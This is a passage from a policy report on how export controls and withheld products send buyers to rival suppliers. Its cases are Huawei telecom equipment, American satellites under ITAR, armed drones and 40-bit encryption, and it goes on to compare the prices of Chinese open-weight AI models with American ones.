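Phone companies build each generation of mobile network largely on top of the one before, so an operator can be locked in to a supplier even if no contract obliges it to stay. An operator with Huawei equipment in its fourth-generation (4G) network can add Huawei's 5G equipment, or it can replace much of what it has already paid for and buy from Ericsson or Nokia, usually at a higher price. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that many countries worried about Chinese espionage or a shutdown in a crisis face this choice.

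A US law of March 2020 set up a program, widely called "rip and replace," to pay phone companies for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the larger figure was what the companies needed, so the gap was a funding shortfall, though people sometimes describe it as a bill that more than doubled.

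At first the commission could cover only about 39.5% of the approved costs. Congress let it borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, and the commission repaid the loan in September 2026 after an auction of radio frequencies, according to FCC (2026).

Nearly all the 126 main projects belong to small phone companies, with two million customers or fewer. Their deadline was May 8, 2026. By mid-June the companies had finished 53, up from 13 the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the unfinished projects got more time. Besides the lack of money, the companies blamed late deliveries, a shortage of workers and bad weather.

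Huawei was never a big supplier in the United States. When it announced in 2013 that it was no longer interested in the American market, it put its sales there at only $1 billion. If removal is this slow in a rich country where Huawei and ZTE supplied mostly small companies, it would be harder in a country that built its whole network with their equipment. Even so, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and three other US allies are phasing Huawei out of their 5G networks, while nine allies still use it, according to *Backfire* (Balbontin 2025), another ITIF report.

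### Lucent, Nortel and Huawei's research

Huawei also gained because its strongest North American competitors collapsed. In 1999 Lucent was the world's largest telecom equipment company, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees. By 2006 its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion and it had 29,800 employees, and that December it merged into the French company Alcatel, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Nortel, once Canada's most valuable company, filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

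Atkinson blames China for much of this, and thinks Nortel and possibly Lucent would still exist without Huawei. But he also describes an unsustainable investment boom after the United States deregulated its phone industry in 1996, when both companies expanded too fast and financed too many new phone companies that could not last. A University of Ottawa team spent three years studying Nortel's failure and interviewed its executives and most of its major customers. The university's *Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (2014) attributes the failure to outside shocks and management decisions. According to The Conversation, the researchers found a culture of arrogance, weak financial discipline and a failure to innovate that cost Nortel important customers.

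The timing also counts against Atkinson's explanation, at least for Lucent. By Balbontin's figures, the share of Huawei's revenue from outside China rose from 21% in 2005 to 75% in 2008, after most of Lucent's decline. Competition within China may still have hurt Lucent, because the market there was growing quickly and the government steered orders to local firms. Nortel was still in business during Huawei's fastest growth abroad, so Chinese competition may have hurt it more. Rubin and colleagues put more weight on American choices, including the government's breakup of the old telephone monopoly, companies' preference for short-term profit, and officials' inaction as the industry declined.

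Huawei's real research spending more than tripled between 2013 and 2020, according to Balbontin, and averaged about 20% of revenue from 2019 to 2023, more than at Ericsson or Nokia. Operators think highly of its technology and would often choose it if the rules allowed, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*. State support probably paid for some of Huawei's research indirectly, by raising its sales. But Atkinson estimates that worldwide research on telecom equipment would have been 20% higher if Ericsson and Nokia had made all of Huawei's and ZTE's sales.

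### Huawei after 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a license to sell to it and would normally be refused. In 2020 the department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Washington was also closing the American market to Huawei and urging its allies to close theirs.

The controls badly damaged Huawei's phone business, whose share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20% in 2019 to almost none, then recovered to 4% by the end of 2024. In telecom equipment, by contrast, Balbontin puts Huawei's share of the world market at 34% in 2024, two points higher than in 2018. Elsewhere in the same report he gives a rise from 29% to 31%, so the small gain is more certain than the exact level. An analyst at Dell'Oro Group, the research firm behind most of these market figures, put the gain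 at about three points since the American campaign began, according to RCR Wireless News' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* (2025).

The market shares show that the controls failed to push Huawei out of the equipment business, but they don't establish Balbontin's conclusion that the controls helped it. Huawei might have grown faster without them, and he acknowledges that its revenue had not fully recovered. China also helped Huawei. State-owned phone companies kept buying from it, and Balbontin reports that the central and Shenzhen governments provided about $30 billion for chip plants. China's share of Huawei's revenue rose from 59% in 2019 to 71% in 2024.

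Huawei's position outside China is weaker, but it still leads. TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* (2025) gives Dell'Oro's estimates for the first half of 2025:

| Company | Share worldwide | Share outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31% | 21% |
| Nokia | 13% | 17% |
| Ericsson | 12% | 16% |
| ZTE | 10% | 4% |
| Cisco | 4% | 6% |

Huawei's worldwide share in 2025 was about the same as in 2024, and its share outside North America reached a record 41% (Signal Integrity Journal, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it gained share outside China, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three points there (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*, 2026). This was partly because demand grew fastest for equipment that carries data between data centers, which some suppliers sell more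 of than others.

### Where Western governments did hold something back

No Western government opened this market to Huawei by stopping its own companies from selling to phone operators, though restrictions did play a small part. In the 1980s, rules agreed among Western allies limited the transfer of advanced telecom technology to China, but a Belgian company and its government successfully lobbied for an exemption. Atkinson also notes that Ericsson and Nokia, which do a lot of business in the United States, need approval under American export rules to sell to certain countries. Approval can take months, which gives Chinese bidders an advantage there. He does not estimate how many contracts the companies have lost because of these delays.

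Huawei was itself a customer of American companies, and it lost access to their products after it had already become the market leader. Balbontin estimates that American companies missed out on at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Huawei found other suppliers, designed its own chips and launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which now runs on more than a billion devices. It had started preparing for American restrictions around 2012, with a large research budget and a government willing to pay for factories. A phone company in Ethiopia that lost its supplier would have had no such preparation, budget or government support.

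## What happened when governments withheld satellites, armed drones and encryption

The US government restricted its companies' sales of commercial satellites, armed drones and encryption software while foreign buyers were ready to pay. These cases are better evidence on whether withholding a product sends buyers to a rival than solar panels and phone equipment, where Western makers lost customers they were free to serve.

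### Satellites become munitions

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708 crashed shortly after liftoff. Insurers wanted an explanation before covering more launches, and engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes joined a committee that reviewed China's account of the failure. The Pentagon concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true cause, and members of Congress feared that this help would also improve China's missiles.

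Congress responded by returning all commercial satellites and their parts to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons, from March 15, 1999. Satellites had been off the list only since 1996. Companies need a State Department license under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to export anything on the list. European governments continued to treat communications satellites as commercial goods.

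Even an American satellite launched on an American rocket for an American customer needed an export license, because European companies underwrote more than 70% of the insurance, as Mowry (2000) pointed out in *Common Ground*. Mowry ran the satellite makers' trade association.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a mandatory survey of space companies, found that the State Department denied fewer than 1% of export applications between 2003 and 2006. The companies still reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the export rules, mostly through delay. That equaled about 17% of their actual foreign sales. Approval of an agreement to share technical know-how with a foreign customer took more than three months on average.

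European manufacturers already built comparable satellites, so customers did not have to wait. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising a satellite as "ITAR-free," meaning that it contained no parts on the munitions list, so its owner could launch it from China. The European Space Agency paid to develop some European replacements for American parts.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 257 organizations said export controls had led foreign customers to design out or avoid American parts. One described itself as "the supplier of last choice." Another found the rules so hard to read that it turned away a Canadian company that wanted magnets for satellites, although the buyer said the magnets were not controlled.

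### How much of the lost market the rules explain

Buyers seem to have moved away from American manufacturers quickly. By Mowry's count, those manufacturers won 75% of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and so suit television and telephone service, from 1995 to 1999, and 38% in the first seven months of 2000. But few such satellites are ordered each year. In 2014 there were 22 orders worldwide, so one contract could change a country's share by more than four points.

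The Air Force Research Laboratory compared longer periods:

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The first column covers 1996 to 1998 for revenue and 1994 to 1998 for launches. Europe's share of all commercial communications satellites rose from 9% to 23% over the same years.

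These numbers became the standard evidence against the controls. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a CSIS commentary, disputes them on several grounds. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the customer ordered it, so much of the fall between 1999 and 2001 came from satellites ordered before the rules changed. The telecom bust also hit American companies hard. The satellite phone operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic canceled a large planned network. The Iridium and Globalstar fleets partly explain the high American shares of the late 1990s, which is why the geostationary row in the table, which excludes them, falls least.

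Hoffner also points out that the studies usually stop before 2009. The American share of manufacturing revenue later recovered, reaching 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. That is good evidence against the claim that the controls had ruined the industry. It is weaker evidence about foreign customers, because US government contracts, for which foreign companies could hardly compete, supplied 75% of American manufacturers' revenue in 2014 (Satellite Industry Association, *State of the Satellite Industry Report*, 2015). The American share also varies widely from year to year. It was 69% again in 2024 and then 47% in 2025 (Satellite Industry Association, 2026).

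Orders for commercial geostationary satellites are a better guide, since they record a buyer's choice when the buyer makes it. American companies won 65% of these orders in 2013 and 59% in 2014, still below their 75% share in the late 1990s. Industry analysts had doubted that buyers would come back, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Many had returned by 2013, although the new rules did not take effect until November 2014.

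The effect of the rules is clearest among Chinese customers. After 1999, no Chinese satellite operator chose a satellite subject to American export rules, and several bought European ones instead, according to The Space Review, an online magazine on space policy. They did so because Washington had made it nearly impossible for them to get American technology.

Even this substitute turned out to depend on American suppliers. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped the ITAR-free line by 2013. It said American companies had been mislabeling controlled parts as commercial ones since about 2000, according to SpaceNews. The satellites Thales had sold as free of American controls had been subject to them all along. The State Department blamed the suppliers and fined at least one of them.

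### What the satellite controls protected

By 2012 the U.S. government thought most of its satellite export controls did little good. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the munitions list gave "no noticeable benefit to national security." Other countries sold equivalents. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 license requests to send satellite parts to 36 friendly countries and approved 95.7% without conditions. The departments added that when foreign companies stopped buying American parts, the United States also learned less about what other countries were building.

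The departments did not recommend selling to everyone. A basic communications satellite could still give an inexperienced country its first military communications or jamming equipment, and they wanted to keep refusing China. Congress took the same approach in the defense act for fiscal 2013, which let the president move commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible list but prohibited exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism (Wolf, *Space Export Controls Update*, 2014).

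The American satellite ban probably slowed China at first. Kim, in an article on China's space program, finds that the controls effectively cut the country off from foreign satellite technology. China responded with a policy of self-reliance, and made 67 launches in 2023. Nobody can say how much of that program China would have built anyway. A CSIS working group, whose findings Young (2009) presented to Congress in *Record Testimony*, thought that other countries' space programs would eventually have grown without American controls, but that the controls sped them up. It gave India as an example.

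### Armed drones and the missile rules

Export controls on drones grew out of controls on missiles. In 1987 the United States and its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that now has 35 members. *Uncrewed Military Systems*, a teaching guide from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, explains that they included uncrewed aircraft because they expected countries to use them to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The strictest category covers systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Members have a strong presumption against exporting these systems, though the agreement is not legally binding.

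The presumption covered the Reaper, the large American drone that armies most wanted after seeing it used in Afghanistan. Washington was also reluctant to sell armed versions of smaller drones. In the mid-2010s it licensed armed drones only to the United Kingdom, which left a gap that China hoped to fill, as a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote at the time. By the time Washington licensed them to Italy, the next buyer, China had sold armed drones to Pakistan, Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, according to Financial Sense.

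China is not a member of the regime. Chinese drones were worse than the Reaper, and some buyers regretted buying them. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, about three years after it got them. That year the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's Chinese CH-4 drones was fully fit for missions. But a government that wanted to watch a border or bomb lightly armed insurgents did not need a Reaper, and for several years it could not have bought one.

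Before 2011 only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones. Over the next nine years 18 more countries got them, and China supplied 11 of the 18, according to research by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann described in DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020). The peer-reviewed version, *Who's prone to drone* (2022), covers 1994 to 2019. It finds that before 2011, democracies and non-democracies were about equally likely to seek and obtain armed drones, after controlling for other differences between them. Afterward non-democracies were significantly more likely to, which the paper attributes largely to China's entry into the market.

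That does not prove that the American refusals caused the purchases. Chinese drones were much cheaper and came with fewer conditions on their use, so some of these governments might have bought them even if Washington had offered Reapers. But the list of buyers suggests that the richest, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, would not have. *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt as the main customers for China's armed drones, and notes that only Pakistan is a major buyer of Chinese arms in general. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates buy most of their weapons from the United States and Europe. Fiala's *China's Drone Diplomacy* describes China as "a supplier of last resort" for them.

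### Loosening the drone rules

Think tanks and manufacturers pressed Washington to loosen its limits on drone exports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2017) urged the Trump administration to treat drones more like ordinary military aircraft and to sell armed ones to close partners. In 2018 the administration let manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour, including the Reaper, as if they fell in the less strict category of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The second Trump administration went further in September 2025, when it said it would review exports of large drones the way it reviews those of crewed aircraft.

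Some customers came back, but slowly. The Emirates agreed to buy up to 18 of a newer Reaper model just before Trump left office in January 2021, then suspended the talks that December over conditions the Biden administration attached. Saudi Arabia has since shown interest in a large order. Meanwhile, Turkey had entered the market. It belongs to the missile regime, but its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the strict threshold. Turkey now leads the world in drone exports, followed by China and then the United States, according to CNAS data reported by War on the Rocks, a defense website.

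The controls may have kept the number of owners low during the 2000s, when few countries could build an armed drone and even fewer would sell one, but they did not do so afterward. Cole (2025), in *Armed Drone Proliferation*, counts 48 states that operate medium-altitude, long-endurance armed drones. The refusals kept American weapons out of some wars, which was one of their purposes, but the governments that Washington turned down had drones within a few years, without American conditions on their use.

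### Encryption at 40 bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10^26 times as many. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, chiefly to protect its ability to read foreign communications. From 1992 it let companies export mass-market software with little delay if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

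American software companies therefore produced two versions of their products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, gave Americans 128-bit encryption and nearly everyone else 40-bit encryption. The 40-bit encryption was soon too weak. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days on computers at his institute. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

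Good substitutes were easy to find. In 1995 Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, published a free implementation of Netscape's security protocol with full-strength encryption. Another Australian program, Fortify, upgraded the export version of Netscape to 128 bits for free. The German company Brokat sold banks an add-on that gave their customers similarly strong encryption. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a similar survey had found 18 months before. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

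Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, also spread abroad from the United States soon after its release in 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Export rules barred his company from sending the program abroad as a file but did not apply to printed books, so the company later published the source code of a new version on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program.

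Yet most people outside the United States kept using American browsers with weak encryption, because it came already installed and few of them knew the difference. Those who switched had something to protect, such as banks, privacy campaigners and presumably criminals and foreign spies. The controls therefore mostly weakened the security of ordinary users, who were of little interest to American intelligence. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found that many companies had also weakened the products they sold in the United States, to avoid maintaining two versions.

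The committee recommended that the government relax the controls gradually and keep some of them, partly to give intelligence and law enforcement agencies time to adapt. Weak default encryption helped those agencies whenever a target was careless.

In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength, after one technical review, to nearly every country not under embargo. People could post open source code online if they notified the government. Few users had to switch back to American products, since American companies still dominated web browsers and operating systems, and the free add-ons were no longer needed. The weakened encryption remained in use much longer. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains still accepted an export-grade method, which let attackers force a modern browser to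 use it.

### When a control leaks

The most important condition for losing ground to competitors is a capable supplier outside the control. Europe was one for satellites from the start, and China became one for drones after 2010. The missile regime was multilateral, unlike the satellite rules, but it had the same weakness once a country outside it could build the product. The rival's product only has to be good enough for the buyer's purpose. Any correct implementation of a published algorithm was good enough for encryption, and a drone was good enough if it could stay up for a day and hit a truck.

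Uncertainty can drive customers away even when no license is refused. American satellite companies lost sales because licenses were slow and buyers couldn't be sure of getting one, or of getting permission to resell later. At a hearing recorded in the Space Foundation's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Hearing Export Controls* (2012), Representative Howard Berman said American controls had become less effective because they had become more unilateral. They dated from a time when the United States dominated the supply of defense technology.

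The rule's breadth made this worse. Because it covered every bolt in a satellite, foreign companies had a reason to avoid all American parts, including ordinary ones that Washington had no reason to withhold. The narrower ban on exports to China lasted longer because Congress kept it when it dropped the rest, and because European satellites contained American components. Controls last longest when they cover something that the rival's product also needs. A later example is Huawei, which lost access to chips made with American technology after 2019.

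Customers who can switch suppliers easily can leave quickly and return quickly. A satellite operator chooses a supplier with each order, so it could go to Europe in 2000 and come back in 2013. An air force that has trained its crews on a drone and bought the weapons and ground stations for it has more reason to stay with its supplier. Downloading an encryption program took minutes, but most people did not bother. So the ease of leaving is a poor guide to how many customers left, particularly when they did not know their product was inferior.

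AI models share features with all three products. A published weight file is as easy to copy as an encryption program, and a user who wants one badly enough will get it. Training a model is more like building satellites or drones, which only a few countries could do well. Losing access to a hosted model is more noticeable than having a short encryption key in a browser, so users have a stronger reason to look elsewhere. For all three products, people with a serious purpose, good or bad, found substitutes fastest.

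## Why Chinese open-weight models are cheap

In June 2026, days after Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) compared its price with that of V4 Pro, the flagship open-weight model of the Chinese startup DeepSeek. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from V4 Pro. The Chinese state covers some costs, as it did for solar panels, but most of the gap has other causes, and part of it disappears in a fairer comparison.

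### Comparing prices

The $3.48 price was already out of date. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) reports that DeepSeek launched V4 Pro at that price in April, then introduced a 75% discount and made it permanent on May 22. The price in June was therefore $0.87, about one fifty-seventh of Fable 5's. When DeepSeek released the finished version of the model in August, it replaced this price with separate rates of $3.96 for peak hours and $1.98 for the rest (DeepSeek, 2026, *Models & Pricing*). Peak hours cover the Chinese working day, so an American company that works by day mostly pays the lower rate.

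Anthropic has cut its prices. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 and $40, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its output price is still 20 times DeepSeek's off-peak output price and 10 times its peak one.

Such ratios compare one of the strongest models in the world with a weaker one. Gordon put V4 at roughly the level of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. A wider comparison, mostly from prices that Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, collected in September, shows American and Chinese models mixed together:

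| Model | Developer's country | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | China | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | $0.75 | $3.75 |
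| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | China | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | United States | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | China | $0.15 | $0.60 |

OpenAI's Luna is a useful comparison for DeepSeek's V4 Pro because the two perform similarly. In August, Luna scored 52 and the finished V4 Pro 53 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests of AI models, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Luna costs less per token than V4 Pro, even at DeepSeek's off-peak rate. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, says Chinese open models run 60% to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. That range fairly describes the price gap with the leading American models, but not with small American ones.

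Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same job, so a low price per token can still produce a high bill. Artificial Analysis therefore reports its average cost per task in its index. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 $1.80 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives costs from the same test of $0.47 for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and $2.75 for Fable 5. Fable 5 cost about three times as much per task as Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 10% more.

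The price gap can close quickly once a Chinese developer has a better product to sell. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same index score in January, when K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Those prices average three parts input with one part output. On the same average, Kimi K3 costs $6.00, five times as much as K2.5 did six months earlier. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, cost $3.68 per task on a newer version of the index, compared with $1.77 for V4 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. Results from that version can't be compared with July's.

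### What the state pays for

Chinese governments support AI in several ways, and for most of them nobody outside has a reliable total.

| Form of support | What is known of its size | Who gets the money or saving first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | Up to 50% off in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Cloud companies |
| Subsidized use of models | No total | Chinese customers |
| Government use | At least 72 local governments running DeepSeek models by March 2025 | Developers and their technical partners |
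| State investment | About $257 million for Z.ai in early 2025 | Developers |
| Local funding for open-source AI | Millions each from Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou | Developers and researchers |

The electricity discounts get the most attention. Luong reports that they often go to data centers with Chinese-made chips. But electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of running a model because the chips are so expensive. If a chip uses 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the electricity costs about 10 cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. Halving the power price would then save about 2% of the rent. Chinese chips generally need more power for the same work, so the discount saves more on them, but part of that saving only offsets their extra power use.

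The discounts have also encouraged building in places with little demand. As of mid-2025, data centers in the three provinces used only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Owners may rent out idle chips below cost, which would be a further, indirect subsidy, like the one created by the surplus of solar factories. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal*, which is sharply critical of Chinese industrial policy, found no evidence that China subsidizes energy more widely across its economy than other countries do.

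According to Luong, the Chinese government also subsidizes consumers' use of hosted models and their purchases of model licenses, because Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. These subsidies lower the bill for a company in Shenzhen, but a company in São Paulo pays the list price and benefits only indirectly, if the extra Chinese business helps the developer cover its costs.

Researchers disagree about how much state support matters. Luong sees sustained state support behind the Chinese developers' rise. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief, concludes that the state's role was substantial but consisted mainly of creating good conditions, including decades of investment in engineering education, public research money and computing infrastructure. It reports little direct subsidy of open-weight developers, although some local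 governments had begun to offer it. DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention.

State investment in developers is harder to classify. Z.ai, a spinout from a Tsinghua University lab, has state investors alongside the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Under World Trade Organization rules, government equity counts as a subsidy only if a private investor would not normally have invested on those terms. By Gordon's account, Z.ai's shares rose more than 800% between its stock market debut in January 2026 and mid-June. Given that gain, the state's earlier investment was not obviously a subsidy, though it may have carried a risk in 2025 that private investors would have avoided.

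### Who covers the losses

Unlike Alibaba or Xiaomi, Z.ai sells little besides AI models, so its accounts show the finances of that business unusually clearly. Most of the figures below come from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which Z.ai published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas. The losses come from The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026).

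| Millions of yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| Gross profit | 95 | 252 |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 50% | 26% |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Loss | 2,360 | 2,070 |

Z.ai makes a gross profit, so on average it charges more for its services than the direct costs of providing them, mainly computing. Its gross margin halved as it shifted from installing models on customers' own machines to selling access to hosted models, which is less profitable. Hosted access grew from 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 87% a year later. The margin on installations also fell, from 66.0% to 48.8% over 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), which uses Z.ai's former name.

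The losses come from research, which cost more than twice as much as the company earned. To cover the cost of research as well as computing from sales, Z.ai would have had to charge about three times as much for the same volume of work. GLM-5.3 would then cost about $13 per million output tokens, still less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. In practice, many customers would have left, and no young AI company sets prices this way. But when Z.ai raised prices by 30% in February 2026, its sales continued to grow. Knowledge Atlas (2026) attributes its pricing power to the quality of its models, and says engineering has cut the cost of each token.

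MiniMax, another specialist developer, is in a similar position. It raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January. Its revenue rose 283% to $116.6 million in the first half of 2026 while its adjusted loss more than doubled, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

Subsidies on the usual Chinese scale would cover little of these losses. Rhodium Group cites an OECD estimate that state support equaled 4.5% of Chinese firms' revenue in 13 industries between 2005 and 2019, against 0.69% in OECD countries. For Z.ai, 4.5% of revenue would have been 43 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about 2% of its research budget. The true share could be much higher, because a company that spends far more than it earns can receive large grants relative to its revenue. Shareholders have clearly paid for most of the research, but it is uncertain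 how many of them were investing for the state.

### Other reasons for low prices

Chinese developers design models that need less computing. Most of their large models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. DeepSeek says that with very long inputs the model needs 27% as much computation per token as its previous version. The French company Mistral used a mixture of experts before DeepSeek did, and leading American models use the design now. American limits on chip exports gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop it further.

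Small models cut costs even further. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has a 27-billion-parameter version that runs on one or two chips. In August, it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below V4 Pro, which is about 60 times its size.

Chinese companies also spend less on training. Luong compares the largest training runs that have published figures for 2025 and finds that xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion that year, mostly in data centers, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion by one estimate and $98 billion by another. American developers therefore have to earn back more. Chinese developers also save money by building on one another's published models and, according to American companies, by distillation.

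Some prices are low because the seller makes its money elsewhere. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and a company that adopts Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Xiaomi, which makes phones, and Meituan, which delivers food, sell their own models at some of the lowest prices in Franzen's list. Meta has the lowest price on the list, at $0.20 per million output tokens on one plan, so the practice is not unique to Chinese companies. The hedge fund High-Flyer owns DeepSeek and paid for its early research. Moonshot raised money from Alibaba and Tencent.

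Competition within China also keeps prices down. The Standard reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have been cutting prices. In September, Meituan temporarily offered its LongCat model at 60% below the normal price. But DeepSeek raised prices in August and Z.ai did so in February, which shows that companies in the same market can charge more when demand is strong enough.

Publishing the weights is partly marketing, since a well-regarded free model attracts engineers, investors and customers. It probably also saves money on safeguards, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines. Anthropic checks requests to Fable 5.2 for signs of cyberattacks or biological weapons, diverts many of them to weaker models and stores conversations for 30 days. Those systems cost money to build and run, but no developer publishes how much, so the share of the price difference they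 explain is unknown.

### The same weights on American servers

Open weights make it possible to test directly how much Chinese support lowers the price of running a model. Anyone can download V4 Pro and sell access to it, and several American companies do. These companies get no discount on their servers from Gansu or Guizhou, and Beijing doesn't pay part of their customers' bills. If they charge about as much as DeepSeek, Chinese help with running costs can't explain much of the low price.

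The table shows what a customer would pay each month for 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. The June figures for V4 Pro come from TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, a price tracker. The other figures use the developers' list prices and those in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Benchmarks* (2026). DeepInfra and DigitalOcean are American hosts.

| Model and seller | June 2026 | November 2026 |
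|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, then 5.2, from Anthropic | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| V4 Pro from DigitalOcean | $311 | $317 |
| V4 Pro from DeepInfra | $273 | $273 |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, peak hours | $91 | $317 |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, other hours | $91 | $158 |

In November, a customer who moved this work from Fable 5.2 to V4 Pro saved $2,242 a month by buying from DeepSeek off-peak, or $2,127 by buying from DeepInfra. So the customer could get about 95% of the saving without using a Chinese data center. At peak hours, DeepInfra was cheaper than DeepSeek. The same work would have cost $66 on OpenAI's Luna.

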